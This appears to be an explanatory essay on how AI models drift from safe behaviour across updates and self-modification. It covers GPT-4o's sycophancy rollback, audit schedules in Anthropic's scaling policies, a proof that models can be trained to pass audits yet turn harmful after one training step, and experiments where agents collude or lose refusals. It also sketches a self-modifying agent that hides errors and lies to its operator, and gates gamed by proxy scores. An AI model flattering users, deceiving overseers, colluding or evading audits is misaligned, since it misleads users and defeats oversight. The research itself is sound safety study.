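According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined candidate improvements in several areas, including user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

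OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how parts that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and three new signals each score it 0.4 points above. Suppose also that the reference policy gives both answers equally often and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The exact solution for preference training then gives the flattering answer with these probabilities:

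| New signals added | Reward of flattering answer relative to candid one | Probability of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.005% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.25% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 12% |
| 3 | +0.2 | 88% |

Each signal adds about a quarter of a percentage point when tested alone. Together these increases would total less than one point, yet the model with all three signals flatters users 88% of the time. This is consistent with the triangle inequality, which applies to steps taken one after another, because the separate tests measure three different steps from the same starting model. If the developer added the signals in sequence and tested after each, the steps would be about 0.2, 12 and 76 points, and a limit of five points per step would stop the second.

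Testing the parts is therefore no substitute for testing the whole. OpenAI did test the whole, in four ways:

- It ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- It ran safety evaluations, mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Experts on its staff spent time talking to the model.
- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use.

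Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' subjective doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

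The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

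The incident is good evidence that changes can interact, but it is little evidence about slow drift. The damage came in one release, and the previous version was good enough to go back to. If the same change had built up evenly over 20 releases, going back one version would have undone only a twentieth of it. Testers who noticed the abrupt change would probably have found 20 slight ones harder to notice. GPT-4o may also have become gradually more sycophantic over its earlier updates, but OpenAI published no scores that would show whether it did.

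### When a full evaluation is due

Companies can't repeat every evaluation after every small change, so they need a rule for when to run the full set. Such a rule involves two comparisons, one to decide whether the model has changed enough to need an audit and another to decide whether it passes the audit. The two comparisons can use different baselines.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models, had an explicit trigger. A new or existing model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

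- The model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant areas had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts both the computation used in training and improvements in algorithms.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as better prompts, had accumulated.

The baseline stayed the same until the next comprehensive assessment, so small gains accumulated. If three successive models each increased effective compute 1.6-fold, the third would reach about 4.1 times the baseline and trigger an assessment. If the rule had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, ten such models could have raised effective compute 110-fold without triggering one.

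The two conditions applied separately, so a model with a 3.9-fold gain and five months of fine-tuning met neither, though Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment. The second condition also measured time rather than change, so six months of light adjustments counted the same as six months of intensive training. Anthropic explained that it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning.

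After each comprehensive assessment, the newly assessed model became the comparator. To pass, a model had to be far enough below fixed capability thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make biological weapons. If passing had instead meant being close to the last assessed model, losses could have accumulated. A moving comparator is much less dangerous when it only determines when the developer runs the next assessment.

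The model can still cross a threshold before its next assessment, so it has to pass each one by a margin. Anthropic's original 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A model six times below a threshold could grow fourfold before its next assessment and still be 1.5 times below. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it did not think evaluations were mature enough to measure one with confidence. Version 2.2 of the policy relied instead on informal forecasts of how far results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

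The original time limit was three months. Anthropic (2026) says that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. With a shorter interval, less change can build up unnoticed, but each audit may be worse at detecting it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current in early December (Anthropic, 2026), replaces the fourfold trigger with a schedule. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, however little they have changed. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed.

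For these separate analyses, small gains add up only while Anthropic leaves the intermediate models unanalysed. A public document released with a model, such as a system card, can count as an analysis. If every release has one, each model is added to those the next is compared with, and a long series of small improvements might never produce a model that counts as "significantly more capable". The scheduled report closes this gap because it is due regardless of the size of the change.

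Each Risk Report must assess the absolute level of risk that remains after safeguards, so its main judgement does not depend on the previous report. But the baseline for judging changes to the safeguards moves with each report. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with the latest report's description or reporting noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. A series of relaxations, each too minor to be noteworthy, could therefore go unreported, though the assessment of absolute risk should reflect their combined effect.

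One threshold in the current policy deliberately measures progress against a fixed past baseline. It concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and one way to meet it is for progress to run at twice the baseline rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. The baseline is both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them. If progress sped up by 20% every year, year-to-year comparisons would always show a 20% increase, even though the rate would have doubled relative to the baseline after four years.

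The evidence in an audit can also depend on earlier versions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. If every report made this argument about a slightly different model, the last model in a long series could be quite unlike those that supplied the original experience. The report also relies on direct assessments of the new models, and it lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

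The policy has also changed, going through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in both April and July 2026. The company records how each version differs from the one before, but it also keeps earlier versions public, so anyone can compare the current rules with the originals.

### Drift between audits and across them

Suppose each update may lower some score by at most ε, and the developer runs a full audit after every m updates. Drift of up to mε can then build up before an audit has a chance to detect it. If an audit tolerates a loss of T from the original, the model in use can be as much as T + mε below the original just before the next audit. To keep the loss within a limit D at all times, the developer needs

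m ≤ (D − T)/ε.

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly. Its developer updates it every week, allows each update to lose up to 0.2 percentage points, and audits it every ten weeks to confirm that it is no more than one point below its original score. The assistant can pass one audit a full point down and lose two more points before the next, for a total drop of three points. To keep the drop within two points, the developer must audit it every five weeks.

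Suppose the assistant loses 0.1 points every week, half of what the weekly check permits. If each audit compares the assistant with the last audited version, every audit measures a loss of one point and the assistant passes. Its accuracy falls to 85% after 50 weeks and 80% after 100. If each audit compares the assistant with the original version, it passes at 89% in week 10 and fails at 88% in week 20. The developer can then repair it or go back to the version from week 10.

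The table gives the largest loss that the rules permit just after a successful audit, in percentage points.

| Updates | Weekly checks only | Audits against last audited version | Audits against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 1 |

An audit with a moving comparator is another per-step bound, applied to steps of m updates each. It reduces the permitted average loss per update from ε to T/m, here from 0.2 points to 0.1, but the total permitted loss still grows linearly with the number of updates. If T is at least mε, the audit adds nothing, because any series of updates that passes the weekly checks will also pass the audit. Adding a yearly review doesn't solve the problem either, because a review that tolerates a three-point loss from the previous year's version permits that loss every year.

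Auditing against the original also makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose the developer tests two versions on separate random samples of questions and wants the standard error of the difference to be half the loss it is looking for. At around 90% accuracy, detecting a loss of 0.1 points takes about 720,000 questions per version. Detecting a loss of one point takes about 7,200, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. Using the same questions for both versions would reduce both figures. In this example, weekly checks would almost always miss the loss, but an audit after ten weeks could detect it with a hundredth of the questions a weekly check would need. If the model keeps drifting from the original, the loss becomes easier to detect with each audit, whereas the difference from the last audited version stays small.

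As with medical software, audits need to compare the current model with the best earlier version as well as the original, or they can miss the loss of gains made since the original. If the developer wants to change the assistant's behaviour on purpose, the original is no longer the right standard, and replacing it requires a separate test.

The formula for m also assumes that every update stays within ε on the measure that the audit covers. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for GPT-4o, so its process did not limit how much one update could change sycophancy, and a single update caused the failure. Longer or more frequent audits with the same tests would not have helped.

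### Predicting behaviour after the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, cannot guarantee that a model will stay safe after even one small update, however good its audit results.

A forbidden pair consists of a query and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers on a list of such pairs. It is robust to a set of training examples if it still gives none of them after one gradient step on those examples, whatever the step size. The theorem states that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. It holds under mild conditions for any non-empty list of forbidden pairs and any non-empty set of training examples.

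For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₂·w₁·x. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same output for every input as setting w₁ to 100 and w₂ to 0.01, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two models. We then train each model for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 0.9, using squared loss and a step size of 0.1. Both models output 1, so the error is 0.1, and the step changes each weight by 0.01 times the other weight.

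In the model with equal weights, both weights fall to 0.99, and the output for an input of 1 becomes 0.98. In the other model, w₁ barely changes, but w₂ falls from 0.01 to −0.99, and the output becomes about −99.

Larger networks allow much finer control. Bakman and colleagues take a network whose last part computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices. They replace W₂ with W₂A and W₁ with A⁻¹W₁, for an invertible matrix A. The two factors cancel, so every output stays the same. After one training step of size η, however, the output for a query x₀ is

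f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄·x₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ − ηx̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + η²(W₂W₁x̄)(x̄·x₀),

where S = AAᵀ and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Before the update, S has no effect on the output, but afterwards it appears in two terms. Bakman and colleagues prove that a suitable S can give f⁺(x₀) any value, including the forbidden answer.

The proof makes several assumptions:

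- The layer between W₁ and W₂ has at least two units, and training changes only these two matrices.
- The model makes at least one error on the training examples.
- x̄ and x₀ are not at right angles, and W₁x̄ and W₁x₀ do not lie along the same line.
- Whoever chooses S knows the training examples and the step size.

A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers at once. The number of these answers that one update can release grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layer.

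To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues deliberately made Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B fragile. They trained each model to give good answers with its current weights but bad answers with the weights that one training step on 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset would produce. They did this for harmful requests, dishonest answers to trivia questions, and facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the results for Llama in per cent.

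| Model and update | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | Score on forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before | 97.5 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary, after the Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 58.2 | 0 |
| Fragile, before | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| Fragile, after the Alpaca examples | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Fragile, after other Alpaca examples | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| Fragile, after Dolly (general instructions) | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
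| Fragile, after GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

Mistral answered 94.8% of the same harmful requests safely before the Alpaca update and 4.4% after it. The effect was severe at step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 the models either failed the tests before the update or barely changed after it.

They also trained Llama to hide random sequences of tokens that would become probable only after an update. The number of sequences it could hide rose roughly in proportion to the rank of the LoRA adapter between ranks 2 and 16, as the second theorem predicts.

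These results do not show that ordinary models are this fragile. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed after any of the updates in the table. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such fragility arises without deliberate training, though they think milder forms might, such as failures after many harmless updates. The fragile language models also did not behave exactly like the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. But anyone training a fragile model can include a known test's questions in the training data, so passing that test would be weak evidence of robustness.

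The theorem implies that an audit certifies only the version audited. Tests of the updated model are still valid and would have detected every severe failure in the table. A developer choosing an audit interval therefore has to measure ε on the model's outputs after each update. A small training step does not guarantee a small ε, as the two-weight model shows.

Auditors can also make trial updates and test the resulting models, but the trial updates need to resemble the real ones. Trial updates on school mathematics would have revealed little wrong with the fragile Llama model, even though one training step on general instructions made it comply with most harmful requests.

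### What a run's own record can certify

Developers also monitor deployed AI systems by reading records of what the systems did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, ask when such a record is enough to certify that a system still serves its authorised goal. Their result resembles the one on black-box tests. If two runs leave the same record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Adding monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

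One of their examples is a coding agent told to update a certain service, which it can reach only through an alias. If the alias points to a different service that gives identical responses, the agent's log looks the same as in a successful run. Authenticated information about which service the alias refers to would show whether the agent updated the right one. In the GPT-4o case, a log of thumbs-up ratings had a similar weakness, because a rating looks the same whether the user liked a helpful answer or a flattering one.

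The proposition applies only where such a pair of runs is possible, which the developer has to establish for each use. Automated monitoring can suffice if the record contains everything needed to judge success, as when a program can check a mathematical proof. Monitors can also give useful statistical warnings without certifying every run.

Li and colleagues also derive a rule for spacing checks within a long task. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. If each unit is correct with probability at least p when all earlier ones were, then L units are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the number of units between checks can be at most

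L* = ⌊ln τ/ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, L* is 13. Raising p to 0.99 increases it to 68, while raising τ to 0.9 with p at 0.95 reduces it to 2.

Errors can still accumulate across the checks. Suppose each check corrects an existing error with probability 0.99 and leaves correct work alone. Over 100 units with a check at least every 13, the probability that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. The same formula gives upper limits of 31% for 1,000 units and 98% for 10,000. The formula also applies to successive model updates if each update is a unit and the probabilities hold, but few developers could justify a probability as high as 0.99. Li and colleagues point out that people who check AI output sometimes miss errors and sometimes spoil correct work.

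One definition of drift depends on who may change the goal. When the person or institution in charge authorises a revision, the revised goal becomes the reference for measuring later drift. Twenty small authorised revisions could therefore take a system far from its original goal while its measured drift stayed at zero. To notice this, the people in charge would have to keep the original goal on file and compare the latest one with it.

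## Agents that modify themselves

People or fixed programs chose most of the updates described so far. Some AI agents now propose changes to their own code, instructions or memory, and some also help decide which changes to keep. An update can then change the standard used to judge the next one. Self-rewarding training already works this way on a small scale, because the latest model scores its own answers. An agent that could rewrite its goals or its rules for accepting changes would have many more ways to change that standard.

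### A chain of self-approval

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates the problem with an imaginary Gandhi. He refuses to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. But he might accept a million for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. Someone then keeps offering him the same pill, for another million each time.

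Suppose the original Gandhi would take at most five pills, because he can be sure of staying a pacifist only if he keeps 95% of his reluctance. After five pills he minds violence a little less, so he is now comfortable with going down to 90%. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and after 100 pills he has no reluctance left. The original Gandhi would have refused to become this final version, even though each version along the way accepted the next.

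Under the Reset policy for medical software, the comparator also changed at every approval, but the criteria were always sensitivity and specificity. Gandhi's pills also change the values he uses to judge his drift. A later Gandhi could know exactly how far he had drifted and see no reason to go back, so measuring drift from the original is not enough. Someone who still cares about the measured drift must also have the power to act on it.

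Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a limit that the agent sets before it changes and commits its later versions to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. He could also give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The friend is safer, because the pills change Gandhi, who would have to keep the oath, but not the friend. Refusing the first pill would also work, but Gandhi would give up five million dollars to avoid a change that hardly affects what he does.

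### Schelling shifts

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI that improves itself. Suppose the AI could perform better by weakening its adherence to some constraint. The original version is confident that a successor with 95% of its adherence would still obey the constraint perfectly, so it makes the change. The successor reasons the same way from its own level of adherence and cuts to 95% of 95%, or 90.25%, which is further than the original was willing to go. A Schelling shift occurs when an agent fails to anticipate that changing a parameter will make its next version more willing to change that parameter again.

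How fast adherence falls along the chain depends on how the tolerance changes between versions. Suppose the original agent accepts a cut of five percentage points in its adherence. Later versions might accept a cut of 5% of whatever adherence remains, another five points each time, or larger cuts as their adherence falls. For the last case, suppose the accepted cut is five points divided by the fraction of the original adherence that remains, so a version with half the original adherence accepts a cut of ten points. The table shows the remaining adherence as a percentage of the original's.

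| Updates | 5% of what remains | Five points each time | Growing cuts | Limit fixed by the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 | 75 | 72 | 95 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 95 |
| 12 | 54 | 40 | 0 | 95 |
| 20 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The first update is the same in every column, so nobody could use it to tell the chains apart. Even after five updates, the three drifting chains are close together.

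The essay argues that such shifts are hard to catch because the original change, the extra willingness and the harmful behaviour may be many updates apart. In one example, an agent increasingly judges human well-being by brain chemistry, but nothing goes wrong until a far more capable version can drug the whole population. Banning large changes would reduce performance and still allow small ones. A rule against changing the same parameter twice in a row fails if the shift comes ten updates later.

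A commenter on the essay replied that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so developers have less need to solve the problem in advance. The commenter made an exception for systems that start well below human ability. The essay's author answered that even an agent of human-level intelligence might wrongly think a small change to its values was safe. Another commenter doubted that all drift is bad, since an agent may revise a value because it conflicts with its others, and the original value would then be the wrong reference for measuring drift.

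### The argument that errors correct themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects errors to shrink if an agent is corrigible, which he uses broadly to mean that it helps its overseers notice its mistakes, correct them and stay in control. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) quotes his reasoning. Even if a corrigible agent's preferences differ slightly from its overseer's, it would want any successor it builds to share the overseer's preferences. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would want a successor with a better idea. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", in which a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible.

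Gandhi lacks this protection because he values peace directly. If he wanted above all to act as the original Gandhi would have wished, then once his reluctance to kill had fallen to 95%, he would know that the original wanted it higher, and he would look for an antidote.

The argument therefore holds only if the agent's wish for correction survives the changes that damage its other values. In terms of the inequality for self-correcting drift, every round must remove a fixed share of the existing error of every kind that matters, with error measured as distance from what the overseer wants. Suppose each round adds 0.1 units of each of ten kinds of error, and the agent removes half of the old error of nine kinds but none of the tenth. The first nine never exceed 0.2 units each, while the tenth reaches 10 units after 100 rounds.

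An agent that modifies itself might plausibly keep some of its errors and hide them. Suppose an agent comes to care about its operator's friends for their own sake, and the operator later falls out with them. If the operator tells the agent to remove every exception to its obedience, the agent might keep its concern for the friends and lie about it. Developers can't simply train such exceptions away, because they have no reliable measure of why an agent acts as it does.

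The user who oversees an agent can drift too. An agent that has learned to present arguments as clearly as possible might persuade its user of something false, even if it answers every question honestly. If corrigibility means deferring to the user's current beliefs, the false belief becomes the agent's new standard, and nothing corrects either of them.

Gillen objects that the basin is essentially an abstract description of how engineers test a design, find its flaws and fix them. On this reading, much of the correction comes from the engineers and stops when they can no longer find the flaws, which may be long before the agent can keep itself on course.

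Defenders can reply that real updates probably move an agent in only a few of the millions of directions in which it could go wrong, so only those need correcting. They can also argue that a long line of successors, all trying to work out what the same people want, would be unlikely to keep making the same mistake. This second reply assumes that errors are fairly independent, but successors that inherit one another's data and code may well share mistakes, which then add up. Developers could test this by planting a known error in a model, letting the model help train its successor, and measuring how much of the error remains in the successor.

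### Coherent bad goals or mere damage

An agent that drifts away from good behaviour could end up competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it could end up working badly. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

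One argument for the hypothesis resembles the argument for rising entropy. An aligned system is in a very specific state, and random changes tend to move things out of specific states. But a misaligned system that hides its misalignment from every test is also in a specific state, and developers would notice and repair most other forms of misalignment. The hypothesis therefore needs some asymmetry between the two states. For example, there might be many more goals that would lead an AI to hide its misalignment than ways to be aligned. Clymer and colleagues know of no test of that claim.

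They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect the drift. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. Alignment declined much faster when few agents in the starting population were stable.

A second model had four parameters and used gradient descent to correct misalignment whenever a detector reported it. Each correction improved the system's alignment but also made the detector slightly less accurate, since both changes reduce the reported misalignment. Alignment eventually fell to zero while the detector still reported no problem. Alignment stayed high when the model included a penalty for distorting the detector, as might happen if the detector relied on internal representations that the system needed for its work.

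A commenter on the post expects drift to damage a model rather than give it bad goals. The commenter thinks breaking a model's fine-tuning should mostly return it to its pretrained behaviour, perhaps with some incoherent bad behaviour. If training that rewards only task completion produces a coherent bad goal, the commenter would not call that drift, because the developer trained for the wrong thing.

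The evidence favours the commenter for current models. In Bach and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the model that lost most of its refusals had moved closest to its pretrained version. Clymer and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was mostly benign, although it had no training in honesty or harmlessness. In their own fine-tuning test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted little, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might hold for more powerful ones.

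### A rising score and a worsening program

A system can also get steadily worse without any change in its goals if its gate measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues prove this with the chain of programs mentioned earlier. In a version with six tasks, suppose the gate gives the program ten seconds per task and counts correct answers. The original program solves all six tasks but takes 15 seconds on each. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another.

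| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Solved within 10 seconds | Solved with enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

Suppose there are n tasks, and version i of the agent answers i of them correctly and quickly, n − 2i correctly but slowly, and i wrongly. Its timed score, which counts only quick correct answers, is i, and its true score, which counts all correct answers, is n − i. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the timed score by one, even though the true score falls by one. Slow correct answers and wrong answers both add zero to the timed score, so the gate cannot detect when one replaces the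 other.

With a 20-second limit, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the gate would reject the first update. The occasional longer evaluation that Moser and colleagues recommend should include the original program, because an evaluation that compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated the loss of one task would approve the whole chain. No single longer limit is enough, since a program that takes 25 seconds per task could go through the same decline under a 20-second limit. It is an open question how fast the loss can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

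A system that can design its updates around the gate poses a further problem. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. For example, the proposed replacement for a program that fails its task might contain a copy of the gate. The replacement runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate approves it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

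Hiding the gate's code makes such a replacement harder to build, but one still exists. Randomising the verdict doesn't help either if the gate's error probability must stay below a third for every candidate. A time limit does block this trick, because the gate needs more time to test a candidate than it gives the candidate to finish, so a candidate that first ran the gate would run out of time. But the six-task chain already works within a time limit, so drift can still occur.

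### Requiring a proof of improvement

The classical proposal for safe self-modification is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a numerical score of how well it achieves its goals. "Better than" is transitive, unlike "acceptable to" in Gandhi's case, so a chain of proven improvements cannot produce a version worse than the original. The guarantee covers only what the designers wrote into the utility function.

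Requiring proof that each change is an improvement also limits progress. To show that a candidate improves on a failing program, the machine may have to prove that the program would never produce the right answer, however long it ran. No sound proof system can do this in every case. Moser and colleagues show that any such requirement rules out infinitely many real improvements.

A second obstacle is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

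Suppose an agent considers building a successor that will take only actions it has proved safe. The agent can't check all those actions in advance, so it needs to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable in general. It can't do this if both use the same formal system. It may be able to do it for a successor with a weaker system, but then each successor in a chain would have a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and Soares and Fallenstein, have studied ways around this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle.

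Current systems test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, and their system tries each change on a coding benchmark. Statistical Gödel machines also limit the risk that these tests approve a bad change.

### What the experiments changed

Most experiments on self-modifying agents do not change the model's weights. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a growing record of past choices and rewards. *SAHOO* had a model revise its answers in response to feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Zhang and colleagues let agents edit their own code.

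| Experiment | What changed | Weights changed? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Han) | history in the prompt | no | 5 rounds |
| Collusion (Han) | shared history in the prompt | no | 3 rounds |
| Bargaining (Han) | shared history in the prompt | no | 6 rounds |
| Revising answers (SAHOO) | improvement prompts | no training described | up to 20 cycles |
| Self-training (Shao) | the model itself | yes | 200 steps |
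| Coding strategies (Shao) | memory | no | 3 rounds |
| Customer service (Shao) | memory | no | 100 rounds |
| Reused tools (Shao) | saved tools | no | 2 tasks |
| Workflow (Shao) | code that organises the model's calls | no | 20 iterations |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang) | the agent's own code | no | 80 and 150 iterations |

In all of these experiments, people fixed the rules for scoring or accepting changes. No version decided how much change to allow in the next, so the experiments do not directly test for Schelling shifts. Some newer systems come closer. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

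### Learning from a record of rewards

For the tool-use test, Han and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They used either GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In round r, an agent saw r easy problems and then hard ones. Using the tool carried a penalty of 0.7 units, and answering directly carried a penalty of 0.2. The table gives percentages for the hard problems.

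| Agent | Tool use, start | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The trained versions began above the ordinary Qwen model and ended slightly below it. Accuracy declined unevenly. With DPO, it fell to 43.3% in round 2, rose to 52.2% in round 3 and then fell again.

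Skipping the tool made sense on the easy problems. A correct answer there earned 1.2 units, so the tool was worth its extra cost of 0.5 only if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points. On hard problems, where a correct answer earned 5.0, a gain of ten points was enough. The agents carried the habit of skipping the tool over to hard problems, where it lowered their expected reward. "Misalignment" is a strong word for this, but developers would still want to know that a handful of easy problems can undo training.

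In the collusion test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each chose whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. When four colluders were needed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion then spread when two or four colluders were needed, but fell, often to near zero, when six or eight were needed.

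The outcome depended heavily on whether the first attempt succeeded. If eight agents choose independently, at least four will collude about 31% of the time when each has a 35.7% chance of colluding, and about 98% of the time when each has a 76.8% chance. Training made a successful start less likely but did not stop agents from copying a success. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

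Training held up better in the bargaining test, where each agent's role was to push a shared value up or down. Over six rounds, DPO-trained agents rarely abandoned their roles, while untrained Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned theirs increasingly often. Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods offer limited defence, but this result suggests that the defence varies with the task. Since no weights changed in any of the three tests, deleting the history should return an agent to its original behaviour.

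### SAHOO's drift measurements

SAHOO used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. It always measured drift from the first version, using an index that combines changes in meaning (38% of the weight), in the distribution of outputs (29%), in structure (21%) and in vocabulary (12%). The index averaged 0.320 for code, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness, all below the limit of 0.44. It rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles. Quality scores improved by 18.3% for code and 16.8% for mathematics, but only by 3.8% for truthfulness, where SAHOO recorded 170 violations of its constraints. More than half of these were fabrications.

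These figures are weak evidence that the safeguards bound drift. One stopping rule ended a run when the index passed its limit, which by itself would tend to keep the averages low. There was no comparison run without safeguards. The index also measures any change, so correcting a wrong answer counts as drift, while a harmful edit of a few words may barely register. The reported share of tasks that converged is also inconsistent, at 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

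### Changes to weights, memory and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested self-training with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the models had not trained on harmful content. In a separate test of a released Absolute-Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

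Changes in memory had large effects without any training. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved software problems for three rounds and stored summaries of the strategies that worked. With those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the memories as references and make its own decision raised the rate only to 66.9%.

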